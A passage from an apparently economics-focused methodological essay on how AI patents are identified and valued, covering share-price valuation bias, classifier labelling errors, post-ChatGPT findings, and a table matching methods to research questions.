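In simplified form, the method multiplies the unusual change in a company's share price by the company's market value. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gains an extra 0.01% on a day when it receives ten patents. That is $100 million, or $10 million per patent. If a company worth $1 billion receives one patent and gains the same 0.01%, the patent is valued at only $100,000. Large companies' patents therefore tend to get high values, whatever they cover. Since IBM, Microsoft and Google own many AI patents, some of the premium may come from the size of the owners.

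Unusually, labelling errors need not shrink the premium here and could even create one, because the method gives the same value to every patent that a company receives on the same day. If the classifier mistakes one of Microsoft's ordinary software patents for AI, the AI group gains a patent with Microsoft's high value. A fairer test would compare days when a company received mostly AI patents with days when it received mostly other patents.

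*The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* avoids part of this problem by leaving out the information technology industry, and finds a premium of 6%. That could be an underestimate, because precision is probably lower in industries where AI is rare. If the labels were as poor as the original AIPD's in the examiners' test, and the errors were unrelated to value, the true premium would be about 18%.

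Wu and colleagues report that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI patents more valuable and led firms to direct more of their innovative effort to AI. Changes in how applicants worded their patents in response to ChatGPT are unlikely to explain the first finding. Because of the delay between filing and grant, applicants wrote most of the patents granted in 2023 before ChatGPT existed.

The owners' share prices are a bigger concern, because investors became much keener on AI companies after the release. A valuation based on share prices would then rise for all of those companies' patents, including any that the classifier had mislabelled. The result might therefore reflect a rise in the value of the companies rather than of their AI patents. Repeating the analysis within firms, and with labels from a second classifier, would help to separate the two.

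Changes in patent wording could more easily distort the finding about effort, because it depends on what firms did after the release. For example, the maker of the apple grader might add a claim in which a language model reports the day's grades. A classifier might then count the patent as AI even though the company's research hadn't changed. One check is whether the increase remains after excluding patents that mention AI only in their narrower claims.

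### Matching the method to the question

Hötte and colleagues recommend the AIPD for studying how widely AI has spread, and citations for studying links between research and invention. The table adds the evidence on labelling errors. For trends, it includes the OECD's search, which is easy to update.

| Purpose | Suitable method | Robustness check |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | A fixed combination of codes and keywords, such as WIPO's or the OECD's, alongside one classifier at a constant threshold | Label samples from early and late years, and report the growth rate from each method |
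| Level | A broad classifier, corrected with a random hand-labelled sample | Give the total under both a strict and a generous reading of AI |
| Ranking of firms | A classifier with a high threshold, or a narrow query | Subtract the false positives expected from each firm's total number of patents, and see whether the order holds |
| Subfield comparison | The AIPD 2023 or FGYZ for speech, vision, language and machine learning; codes for evolutionary computation; hand labels for AI hardware | Measure precision and recall separately for each subfield, and for each country if the study compares countries |
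| Regression | Classifier labels combined with a hand-labelled sample that includes the outcome | Test whether the errors are related to the outcome, then repeat the analysis with a second set of labels |
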